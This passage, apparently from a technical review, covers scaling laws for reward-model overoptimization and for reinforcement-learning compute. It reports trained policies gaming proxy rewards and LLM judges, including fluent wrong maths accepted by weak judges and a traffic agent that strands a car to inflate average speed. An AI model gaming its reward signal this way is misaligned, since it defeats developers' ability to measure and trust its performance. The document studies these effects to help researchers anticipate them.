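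### Three questions in dispute

Evidence can help answer three remaining questions, one of which is whether the curves forecast anything. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two reinforcement learning runs. One formula rises without limit in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and the other approaches a ceiling. They diverged only when extended to later training. The model trained on maths then stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the model trained on maths and code levelled off, so neither formula gave the better forecast for both runs.

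The curves may not hold in other setups. In the same study, extrapolation was consistent on maths benchmarks but less reliable on coding and planning. Zheng and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm, and they doubt that a single law covers every environment.

Finally, the curves might not reveal agents' dispositions, as a small example from Craftax illustrates. Agents with little training earned much of their reward by fighting enemies. After about three times as much training, they had learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward, and had largely stopped fighting on the way, although fighting was still rewarded. Zheng and colleagues think this switch explains why a smaller model briefly overtook a larger one. Scores were improving both before and after the switch, so someone who saw only the scores would not have known that the agents had stopped fighting.

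## Laws for optimizing against a reward model

The oldest of the fitted laws for post-training describes overoptimization. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so if developers train a policy against one for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers had often seen overoptimization happen, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it carefully enough to write down formulas.

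### A reward model in place of people

To draw a curve of overoptimization, researchers have to know how good the answers are at every stage, and paying people to judge that many answers is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set a tenth of the pairs aside for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. The score from each smaller model was a proxy reward.

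They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy while keeping track of both rewards. They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. (A program that checks answers can also do the picking, which leaves much less room for error.)

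One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. Results on single prompts are this erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

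The pothole also scored higher than the sponge, even though most people would call the sponge the right answer. The gold model makes mistakes too, and this kind of experiment cannot detect them. Gao and colleagues regard this as the experiment's main limitation.

### Two curves with a peak

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold scores. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

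*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole benefit is gone. The reinforcement learning curve has a slope of α − β − β ln *d*, so it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β*d*.

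These examples use invented constants to illustrate the scale. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 when *d* = e^1.5 = 4.48, or about 20 nats. It falls back to its starting value at *d* = e^2.5 = 12.2, or 148 nats.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n in the experiments, both in improving the answers and in making them worse. A policy can drift far from its starting point in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, so KL divergence is reasonable for measuring optimization within one method but poor for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

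The constants varied smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size, while β fell as the proxy grew, so one could estimate the best gold reward attainable with a reward model of a size that nobody has trained. The size of the policy seemed to matter less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started higher and gained less than the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the curve, although Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

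### From 1,000 samples to 60,000

Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n instead of measuring it:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula can be derived by ranking every possible answer by its proxy reward, with the rank *u* running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, so its density is 1. The best of *n* samples tends to rank near the top, with density *n u*^(*n*−1). The logarithm of the ratio of this density to the first is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. For the best of *n* samples, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so the logarithm averages ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is the formula. It gives 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

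Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the curve fitted to the earlier data accurately predicted the new results. This was a fairly demanding advance prediction. With the invented constants above, the gold reward is still just short of its peak at 1,000 samples and has dropped from 1.25 to 1.16 by 60,000, so a forecaster would have to predict a fall after seeing only a rise. However, the formula depends on *d*, which increases by only about 30% with sixty times as many samples.

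The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. It also extended well from low to high KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues chose it after trying several formulas on data they had already collected.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, corrected the expression for KL divergence by proving that it is an upper bound, not an equality. Suppose a policy has two answers, each with a probability of 50%, and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n can at most move the probabilities from 50/50 to 100/0, a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The derivation from ranks assumes that no two samples are the same, so the formula works well for long answers, which rarely repeat, and badly for short ones.

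This does not weaken the advance prediction. In the best-of-n experiments, *d* was calculated from *n* alone, so a curve that forecasts gold reward from one also forecasts it from the other. It does make comparisons with reinforcement learning a little less reliable, because researchers measure KL divergence directly in that setting.

### What the formulas do not fit

Gao and colleagues could not find a good formula for the proxy reward, even though the policy is optimized for it directly. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to *d*, but a straight line fitted poorly, and extrapolations were too low. This is inconvenient because a developer who uses real human preferences can measure the proxy reward at any time, but has to pay for new judgements to measure the gold reward.

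More preference comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β did not vary with the amount of data in a simple way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance.

The reinforcement learning formula must also be wrong near the start of training. As *d* approaches zero, −ln *d* grows without limit, so the formula implies that the policy at first improves infinitely fast with *d*. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln *d* with ln(1 + *d*), which makes the slope at zero finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They kept the original because it worked, though they had no theory that implied it.

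The formula does make a prediction about a common remedy for overoptimization, which is to stop now and then, collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model. Suppose that there are *k* rounds, that each covers a distance of *d*/*k*, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Adding up the rounds gives

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*)

With the invented constants, three rounds would add 0.2 × 4.48 × ln 3 = 0.98 at the old peak, roughly doubling the gold reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes simulations of such rounds, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from one round to the next, but the improvements began to level off after three. Under the formula, they would slow down but never stop. Gao and colleagues had expected the formula to fail for large numbers of rounds, but could not say at what number.

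### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) classification of four kinds of Goodhart effect to consider why the peak occurs.

**Regressional.** The proxy equals the gold reward plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution around zero, then

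expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

When the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 1.5, and an answer with a proxy reward of 4 is still better, at 2. This effect can make the gold curve less steep than the proxy curve, but cannot make the gold curve turn down.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization leads to unusual answers, for which the proxy no longer tracks quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may give high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

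**Causal.** The proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, this effect would look much like the regressional one.

**Adversarial.** The policy deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward as the regressional effect, and suspect that extremal effects mostly explain β. On that reading, β falls as reward models grow because larger ones score unusual answers more accurately. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't run an experiment that separates the effects.

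They did not expect to see any adversarial effect, because their models were too weak to carry out such a strategy. They warn that the laws may break down once models are strong enough, and advise caution in extrapolating them. This gives sceptics a strong objection, because the laws are best supported for models that were incapable of the behaviour people now worry about most. The policies in these experiments dated from 2022 and had at most 6 billion parameters, and today's models are far more capable.

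### Other methods, and a case without a peak

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs, even though there is no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As the policies moved away from their starting points, the share of comparisons they won rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best results often came after a quarter of a single pass through the data.

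The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results are good evidence that the hump is common, but give little reason to prefer either the reinforcement learning formula or the best-of-n formula over the other.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrains the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and people prefer A to B exactly as often as B to A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then minimizes DPO's loss. This includes a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B, but also one that gives both zero probability and always answers C, which nobody has rated.

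A more recent experiment, in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), produced no hump. Wang trained two small models on school maths problems, using other language models to judge whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answers. In 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and with weak judges it collapsed. One judge went from accepting 68% of a model's answers to accepting practically all of them, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 9%. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a slip at the end, such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

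As a control, Wang used the same recipe with a reward for correct answers. The larger model improved by about 5 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the earlier runs. The smaller model did not measurably improve under either reward. In the law's terms, α was close to zero, and a developer counting on a period of safe improvement before the peak would not have got one. Wang also tested blind whether measurements made before training could predict how badly a judge would fail, but the result was inconclusive.

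### Deriving the rise

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error, but theorists can now derive part of the shape. Imagine changing a policy very gently, by multiplying the probability of each answer by e^(*sz*) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here *z* is the answer's proxy reward, in standard deviations from the mean, and *s* is a small number. The KL divergence is then about *s*²/2, so *s* is about √2 times *d*. The gold reward rises by about *s*ρσ, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. Putting these together,

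gain ≈ √2 · ρσ · *d*

This explains why the square root of KL divergence is the natural scale. It also lets us interpret α. If σ is 1, for example, a correlation of 0.7 would make α about 1.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) takes the calculation one step further and derives a gain of *Ad* + *Bd*², the same form as the best-of-n formula. Researchers can calculate both constants from statistics they measure before optimizing anything. Choi and colleagues estimated the constants from 30% of the items in several sets of human-rated text and predicted the gain on the other 70%. Their predictions had smaller errors than predictions based on *A* alone or on the raters' reliability.

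That is a real advance on fitting a curve, and it uses human ratings. But the forecasts only go up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues went to 10. Choi and colleagues say that a negative *B* means the gain is slowing, and that they do not predict a collapse. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half what the idealized calculation gave.

### How much the preference data can support

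Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question of data that Gao and colleagues had left untidy. They conclude that with *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the best attainable gain grows like

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

The proof uses a simplified setting in which each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the comparisons were chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The proof has one part for each limit.

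1. **The KL budget.** The starting policy picks answers without regard to their rewards. Changing its choices can raise the expected reward by at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive number *t*. This follows from a standard inequality that relates averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. The bound is tightest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).
2. **The data.** *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. At best, the policy finds the highest of about 2*pM* normally distributed rewards, and the highest of *N* such rewards is on average no more than σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean.

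The gain cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits. When the correlation is perfect, the gentle-change formula gives the KL limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy for which the gain comes within a constant factor of the bound, so no one could tighten the bound by more than that factor in this simplified setting.

They then tested the part about data in a larger version of the original experiment. They used a reward model of 70 billion parameters for the gold reward, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples, and fitted *a* + *b*√(ln *M*) to the results. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation (R²). For the smallest proxy, a formula with √*M* accounted for only 80%.

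These figures come from labels without noise. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, R² fell to 95 or 96%. For the smallest proxy, a formula with plain ln *M* fitted almost as well as one with its square root (99.0% compared with 99.2%), and slightly better once the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because ln *M* only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over such a short range its square root is nearly a straight line. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. In the four prompts they inspected, the gold rewards did not follow a normal distribution, so either the result is more general than the proof, or something other than the proof's mechanism explains the fit.

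Whichever formula is right, returns diminish quickly. Under the square-root formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add less than a third of what the previous 500-fold increase added.

### A plateau or a decline

The bound stops rising once *K* exceeds roughly ln *M*, and Aouad and colleagues advise developers not to go much further because of the risk of overoptimization. Their theory predicts that the gold reward will plateau, but it does not explain why the gold reward falls. With the proxy they use to show that the bound is attainable, a larger KL budget can never lower the gold reward. That proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so on average the two rewards are equal, and raising one raises the other.

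In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask what happens as developers loosen the KL penalty. If the error is independent of quality and both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, expected quality rises without limit. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad ones. This agrees with the extremal interpretation of β. However, nobody has yet derived β or the position of the peak from a description of the reward model's errors, so the half of the law that matters most for safety is still only fitted to data.

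### Extreme errors and sudden transitions

The laws treat *d* as a measure of how badly a policy can go wrong. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy reward exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy could raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 by giving answers that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Giving answers that score above a million in one case out of 100,000 would also work, and requires only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, either would require about 10 nats.

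A policy can thus have an enormous proxy reward and a KL divergence close to zero, while its answers are on average no better than before. A KL penalty would not prevent this, and a plot of gold reward against *d* would give no warning. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality has, the outcome is even worse, because quality falls as proxy reward rises among the answers with the highest proxy rewards.

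Present reward models don't seem to be like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found that the scores looked light-tailed, in one case roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but those they found were so improbable that producing the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by a few hundredths of a point. A reward of 0 or 1 for passing tests is also safe from this problem, because it has no extreme values. Other rewards may not be safe. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent that earns its reward by trading could have this problem.

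Behaviour can also change too suddenly for a smooth curve to capture. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including road traffic and pandemic response. In five of the nine cases, the flawed reward led to a policy with a low true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped abruptly once the agent's network passed a certain size.

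In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to join a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. The many cars on the motorway then kept up their speed, so the proxy reward rose, but the passengers stuck on the slip road made the average journey much longer.

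Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to catch every case of reward hacking. Their evidence bears only indirectly on language models, because they used small agents and hand-written rewards. They also mostly varied the size of the agent, whereas the laws describe a policy of fixed size as it moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to overoptimization, but they compared only two sizes, which is too few to show where a jump might be.

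## Sigmoid curves for reinforcement learning compute

Gao and colleagues' laws describe what goes wrong when a reward model stands in for human judges. When a program can check the answers, the reward is much harder to exploit, and developers are more concerned with how much the model will improve with further training. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this question. They concluded that performance follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, and that developers can forecast the rest of a run from its first part, as long as the training recipe is stable.

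### The formula

After an amount of compute *C*, the pass rate *R* is

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start and *A* is the asymptote, so *A* − *R*₀ is the most the model can gain. *C*_mid is the compute at which it has made half of that gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

The formula is easier to read as a ratio. The gain made so far divided by the gain still to come equals (*C*/*C*_mid)^*B*. If *B* is 1, the ratio at *C*_mid is 1 to 1, so the model has made half its gain. At four times *C*_mid the ratio is 4 to 1, or 80% of the gain, and at eight times it is 8 to 1, or 89%. For a model that starts at a pass rate of 30% and has an asymptote of 60%, the pass rates at these three compute levels are 45%, 54% and 56.7%.

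A larger *B* concentrates the gain in a narrower range of compute. If *B* is 2, the model has made 6% of its gain at a quarter of *C*_mid and 94% at four times *C*_mid. If *B* is 1, it has already made 20% at a quarter of *C*_mid.

### How the researchers fitted it

Khatri and colleagues ran most of the experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. They then trained it on Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 maths problems, after setting aside 1,000 at random. Because training repeated the remaining problems several times, the curves describe the average pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems. The forecasts therefore apply to new problems from the same source, not to other kinds of test.

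The researchers started with a version of GRPO without a KL penalty and compared design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which they tested in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours (about eight days on 80 GPUs) and then in longer runs.

To fit a curve, they tried every asymptote from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of *C*_mid. They found the best *B* for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems. The pass rate rises steeply and almost linearly during that period, and it follows the sigmoid only later. The cutoff hardly mattered in the largest run, where fits to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 0.645 whether they started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours.

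Khatri and colleagues also repeated one ScaleRL run twice to see how much the constants vary by chance. The asymptotes differed by at most 0.015 either way, so they adopted a margin of error of 0.02. This is a sensible precaution, but it is based on only three runs of one stable recipe. They could not give a general margin for *B*.

### Two long forecasts

In the best-known result, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run matched the measurements up to 100,000. The researchers did the same with Llama-4 Scout, a larger model from Meta that uses only some of its parameters for each token (a mixture-of-experts model). They fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 45,000, and the later points again lay close to the curve.

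They obtained similar matches when they fitted half of a run with longer answers, larger batches, or maths and code together. These are some of the constants:

| Run | *C*_mid (GPU-hours) | *B* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
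| Maths and code: maths problems | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Maths and code: coding problems | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

The 100,000 GPU-hour run is the one with the batch of 2,048, and we can use its constants to work out how demanding the forecast was. According to the curve, the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Since the whole gain is at most 64.5 percentage points, the second half of the run added at most about 3 points, and a guess that the pass rate would stay flat would have been wrong by no more than that. The forecast for Scout was harder, because that model went from 90% to 98% of its gain, a difference of up to 6 points.

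The forecasts could still have been wrong, because the run could have collapsed, as several others did, or kept climbing. But doubling the compute is a fairly mild test when the curve is already flattening.

### What raised the asymptote

In the early comparisons, two changes to details of the algorithm raised the asymptote a lot. Both involve a correction that large training runs need because some GPUs generate answers while others update the model. The policy has often changed by the time an answer is used in an update. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

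If the policy hasn't changed, this ratio should be exactly 1. In practice, the two groups of GPUs run different software, which rounds numbers differently, so the ratio is slightly off. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, explains why such small errors can ruin a run. A model turns its raw scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which magnifies any error in the scores. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, represents numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Rounding can therefore shift a raw score near 20 by 0.06, which changes the token's probability by about 6%. The steps in a 32-bit format are about 65,000 times smaller.

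When Khatri and colleagues computed only the model's final layer in 32 bits, the asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A theory that predicts training would have to account for such a large effect from numerical precision.

The other change was to the loss, the quantity that each update tries to reduce. GRPO and a popular variant called DAPO ignore a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction that training is pushing it. Suppose the upper limit is 1.26, and a token in a correct answer has gone from a probability of 1% to 2%. Its ratio is 2, so it contributes nothing more to the update. A newer loss, CISPO, limits the token's weight but keeps the token in the update. Both CISPO and GSPO, which uses one ratio for a whole answer, reached a much higher asymptote than DAPO. DAPO's asymptote also rose and then fell as the researchers loosened the limit, while CISPO gave about the same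 result with limits of 4, 5 and 8.

Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised the asymptote too, as the table shows.

### What changed only the speed

Other choices mostly affected how quickly a run approached its asymptote. These included how to average the loss over tokens, how to scale the advantages, and how to coordinate the two groups of GPUs. To coordinate the GPUs, the researchers settled on PipelineRL, which reduces their idle time by sending each new version of the model to the answer-writing GPUs immediately, even in the middle of an answer.

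The division between choices that affect speed and choices that affect the asymptote is not entirely clean. Khatri and colleagues list the choice of which problems to revisit among those that affect speed, but in their early comparisons, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time gave a higher asymptote. They also describe PipelineRL in one place as affecting efficiency and in another as one of the few choices that shift the asymptote.

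In the leave-one-out tests, the researchers started from the full ScaleRL recipe, changed one choice at a time back to its original setting, and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the asymptotes were within the 0.02 margin. Even reverting to the DAPO loss or the lower precision made no clear difference to the asymptote, although with DAPO the steepness *B* fell from 2.01 to 1.77.

The precision fix added 9 points in an early recipe and almost nothing in the final one. It helped again on Scout, and the researchers also report large gains with GRPO- and DAPO-style losses, where it reduces numerical instability. They argue that a choice that looks redundant in the final recipe can still be decisive in another setup, so they keep all such choices, which seems wise.

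The effects of design choices don't simply add up, so no one can estimate the asymptote of a new recipe from a list of its ingredients. Someone has to start running the recipe and fit a curve to the results. An optimist can fairly answer that this still saves a lot of compute, because a 16,000 GPU-hour trial uses less than a sixth as much as the largest run.

### Why an early leader can lose

A recipe can have a small *C*_mid and a low asymptote, which makes it look good in a short trial and bad in a long run. For example, the standard ScaleRL run learns more per GPU-hour at first than the run with longer answers, because longer answers take more compute. If both start from a pass rate of 30%, their constants imply that the standard run is at 54% after 5,000 GPU-hours and the other is at 36%. After 100,000, the standard run is at 61% and the other is at 64%. The curves cross at around 35,000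 GPU-hours, and a different starting pass rate would move that point somewhat.

A developer who chose whichever recipe was ahead after 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues warn in their conference slides that you "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer". They recommend choosing a recipe first for its asymptote and only then for its speed.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same crossing, using about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how many answers to sample for each problem. With few answers, the pass rate rose quickly but levelled off early, while with more it rose for longer. The best number therefore increased with the compute budget, up to a point. In one set of tests, 512 answers per problem remained the best choice, although the tests included numbers as high as 2,048.

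In a review of the work, *How to scale RL* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert writes that the curves seem most useful for comparing design choices and reveal less about the nature of models than the pretraining laws do. Lambert adds that the pretraining laws could have looked much the same at first.

### Why not a power law

Pretraining researchers normally fit power laws. For a pass rate, the equivalent would be

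*R* = *A* − *D*/*C*^*B*

where *D* is another constant. As *C* shrinks, this formula falls below zero and keeps going, which a pass rate cannot do. Anyone using it has to throw away early data, and a reinforcement learning run doesn't have much to spare. The longest run produced only about 75 measurements.

Khatri and colleagues' main argument is that the power law gave bad forecasts. Fitted to their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. When they started the fit at 5,000 instead, the prediction dropped to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The power law found the right level only when they fitted it to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, by which time a forecast is of little use. (The sigmoid search did not allow asymptotes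 above 0.80, but 0.645 is well below that limit, so the limit did not produce the answer.)

Late in a run the two formulas are almost the same. When *x* is small, 1/(1 + *x*) is roughly 1 − *x*, so for large *C* the sigmoid becomes

*R* ≈ *A* − (*A* − *R*₀)(*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*

which is a power law. They differ in the early and middle part of the run, and that is the part a forecaster has to work with.

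A more serious alternative to the sigmoid is a logarithmic formula, which has no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted both. The middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when plotted against log compute, so the two are hard to tell apart before the sigmoid starts to flatten. On one set of competition problems, the sigmoid explained 98.1% of the variation and the logarithmic formula 98.2%. On another maths benchmark, the best-fitting sigmoid had an asymptote of 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, so it gave little information about the true ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess and chose the logarithmic formula because most of their runs ended long before any plateau. It is therefore still uncertain whether early data can locate an asymptote at all.

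### The recipes that dropped out

Khatri and colleagues claim only that stable recipes are predictable, and many of the recipes they tried were not stable. Their original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000. Several GSPO runs suddenly got worse mid-run. Restarting from an earlier copy of the model fixed the 8-billion-parameter runs, but the problem kept recurring on Scout. The researchers kept the first comparisons short partly because some options would have become unstable in longer ones, and they gave more compute to the options that stayed stable.

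They therefore selected for part of the regularity they report. It is a bit like forecasting marathon times from the halfway split after leaving out everyone who collapsed. The forecasts may be excellent for the remaining runners, but they don't predict who will finish.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can recognize a stable recipe in advance. If "stable" only means that a run has kept to its curve so far, the claim is nearly true by definition. Khatri and colleagues offer an independent sign of instability, the share of answers cut off by the length limit. In runs with the standard batch size, training typically broke down once this share reached 10–15%. In the ScaleRL runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, it stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. A forecaster could turn this into a rule, such as not forecasting any run above 10%, and others could test the rule on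 new recipes. So far, though, the threshold comes from the same runs it is supposed to explain. It may also miss some failures. The researchers looked for a bug behind the GSPO collapses and did not find one.

Nobody expects pretraining laws to describe runs that became unstable either, and developers mainly want forecasts for recipes they would use. ScaleRL also stayed stable when the researchers changed the model, the batch size, the answer length and the mix of tasks, although they had developed the recipe using one model and one set of maths problems. If the recipe had worked only by luck, it should have failed at least one of those tests.

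Cheng and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to a replication by another group. They fitted sigmoids to runs with three different models, and they also say that predictable trends require a "healthy" recipe. Which recipe was healthy depended on how hard the problems were. Training on easy problems worked best with a KL penalty and a bonus for keeping entropy up, but these terms made training unstable on hard problems, so the researchers removed them. Someone working with a new set of problems would therefore have to find a healthy recipe before forecasting.

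They also discarded more data than Khatri and colleagues did, keeping only the points in each run where the pass rate first entered a higher band. This suits their purpose of finding the best result attainable for each budget. But a run that climbs to 60% and then collapses leaves the same points as one that stays at 60%, so their fits are evidence that the best results improve smoothly with compute, but much weaker evidence that individual runs do.

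The results may also depend on the choice of problems. Lambert points out that Khatri and colleagues used essentially one maths dataset, and says that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on worked solutions is often enough to solve most problems of this kind. Lambert calls it essential for someone to reproduce the trends on different data. In Khatri and colleagues' own small-batch runs, performance kept improving on the held-out problems after it had stopped improving on other benchmarks, so a rising sigmoid did not mean that everything developers care about was improving.

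### Where the shape might come from

Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it worked. Since then, theorists have tried to derive curves of this kind.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* treats a response as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out. Its scaling laws come from a simplified version with one training problem, in which the model's skill at carrying out each strategy has stopped changing and training only makes the valid strategies more likely. Over a limited stretch of training, the resulting curve stays close to a sigmoid, typically within a few percentage points. It also stays close to the logarithmic formula, so the derivation explains why both fit well but gives no general reason to prefer one.

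This sort of curve arises even in a toy model. In the one-parameter model from the GRPO example, the chance of a right answer is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). With large groups of answers, GRPO's average update to θ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Once *p* is close to 1, that is about e^(−θ/2), so e^(θ/2) grows in proportion to training time. The odds of a right answer, e^θ, therefore grow with the square of training time. This is the late part of a sigmoid with *B* = 2, close to the 1.92 of the standard ScaleRL run.

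This agreement is probably a coincidence. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the same calculation would give *B* = 1, yet Khatri and colleagues tried training with and without such a division and found little difference. An exponent that fits the data well can therefore tell us little about its cause.

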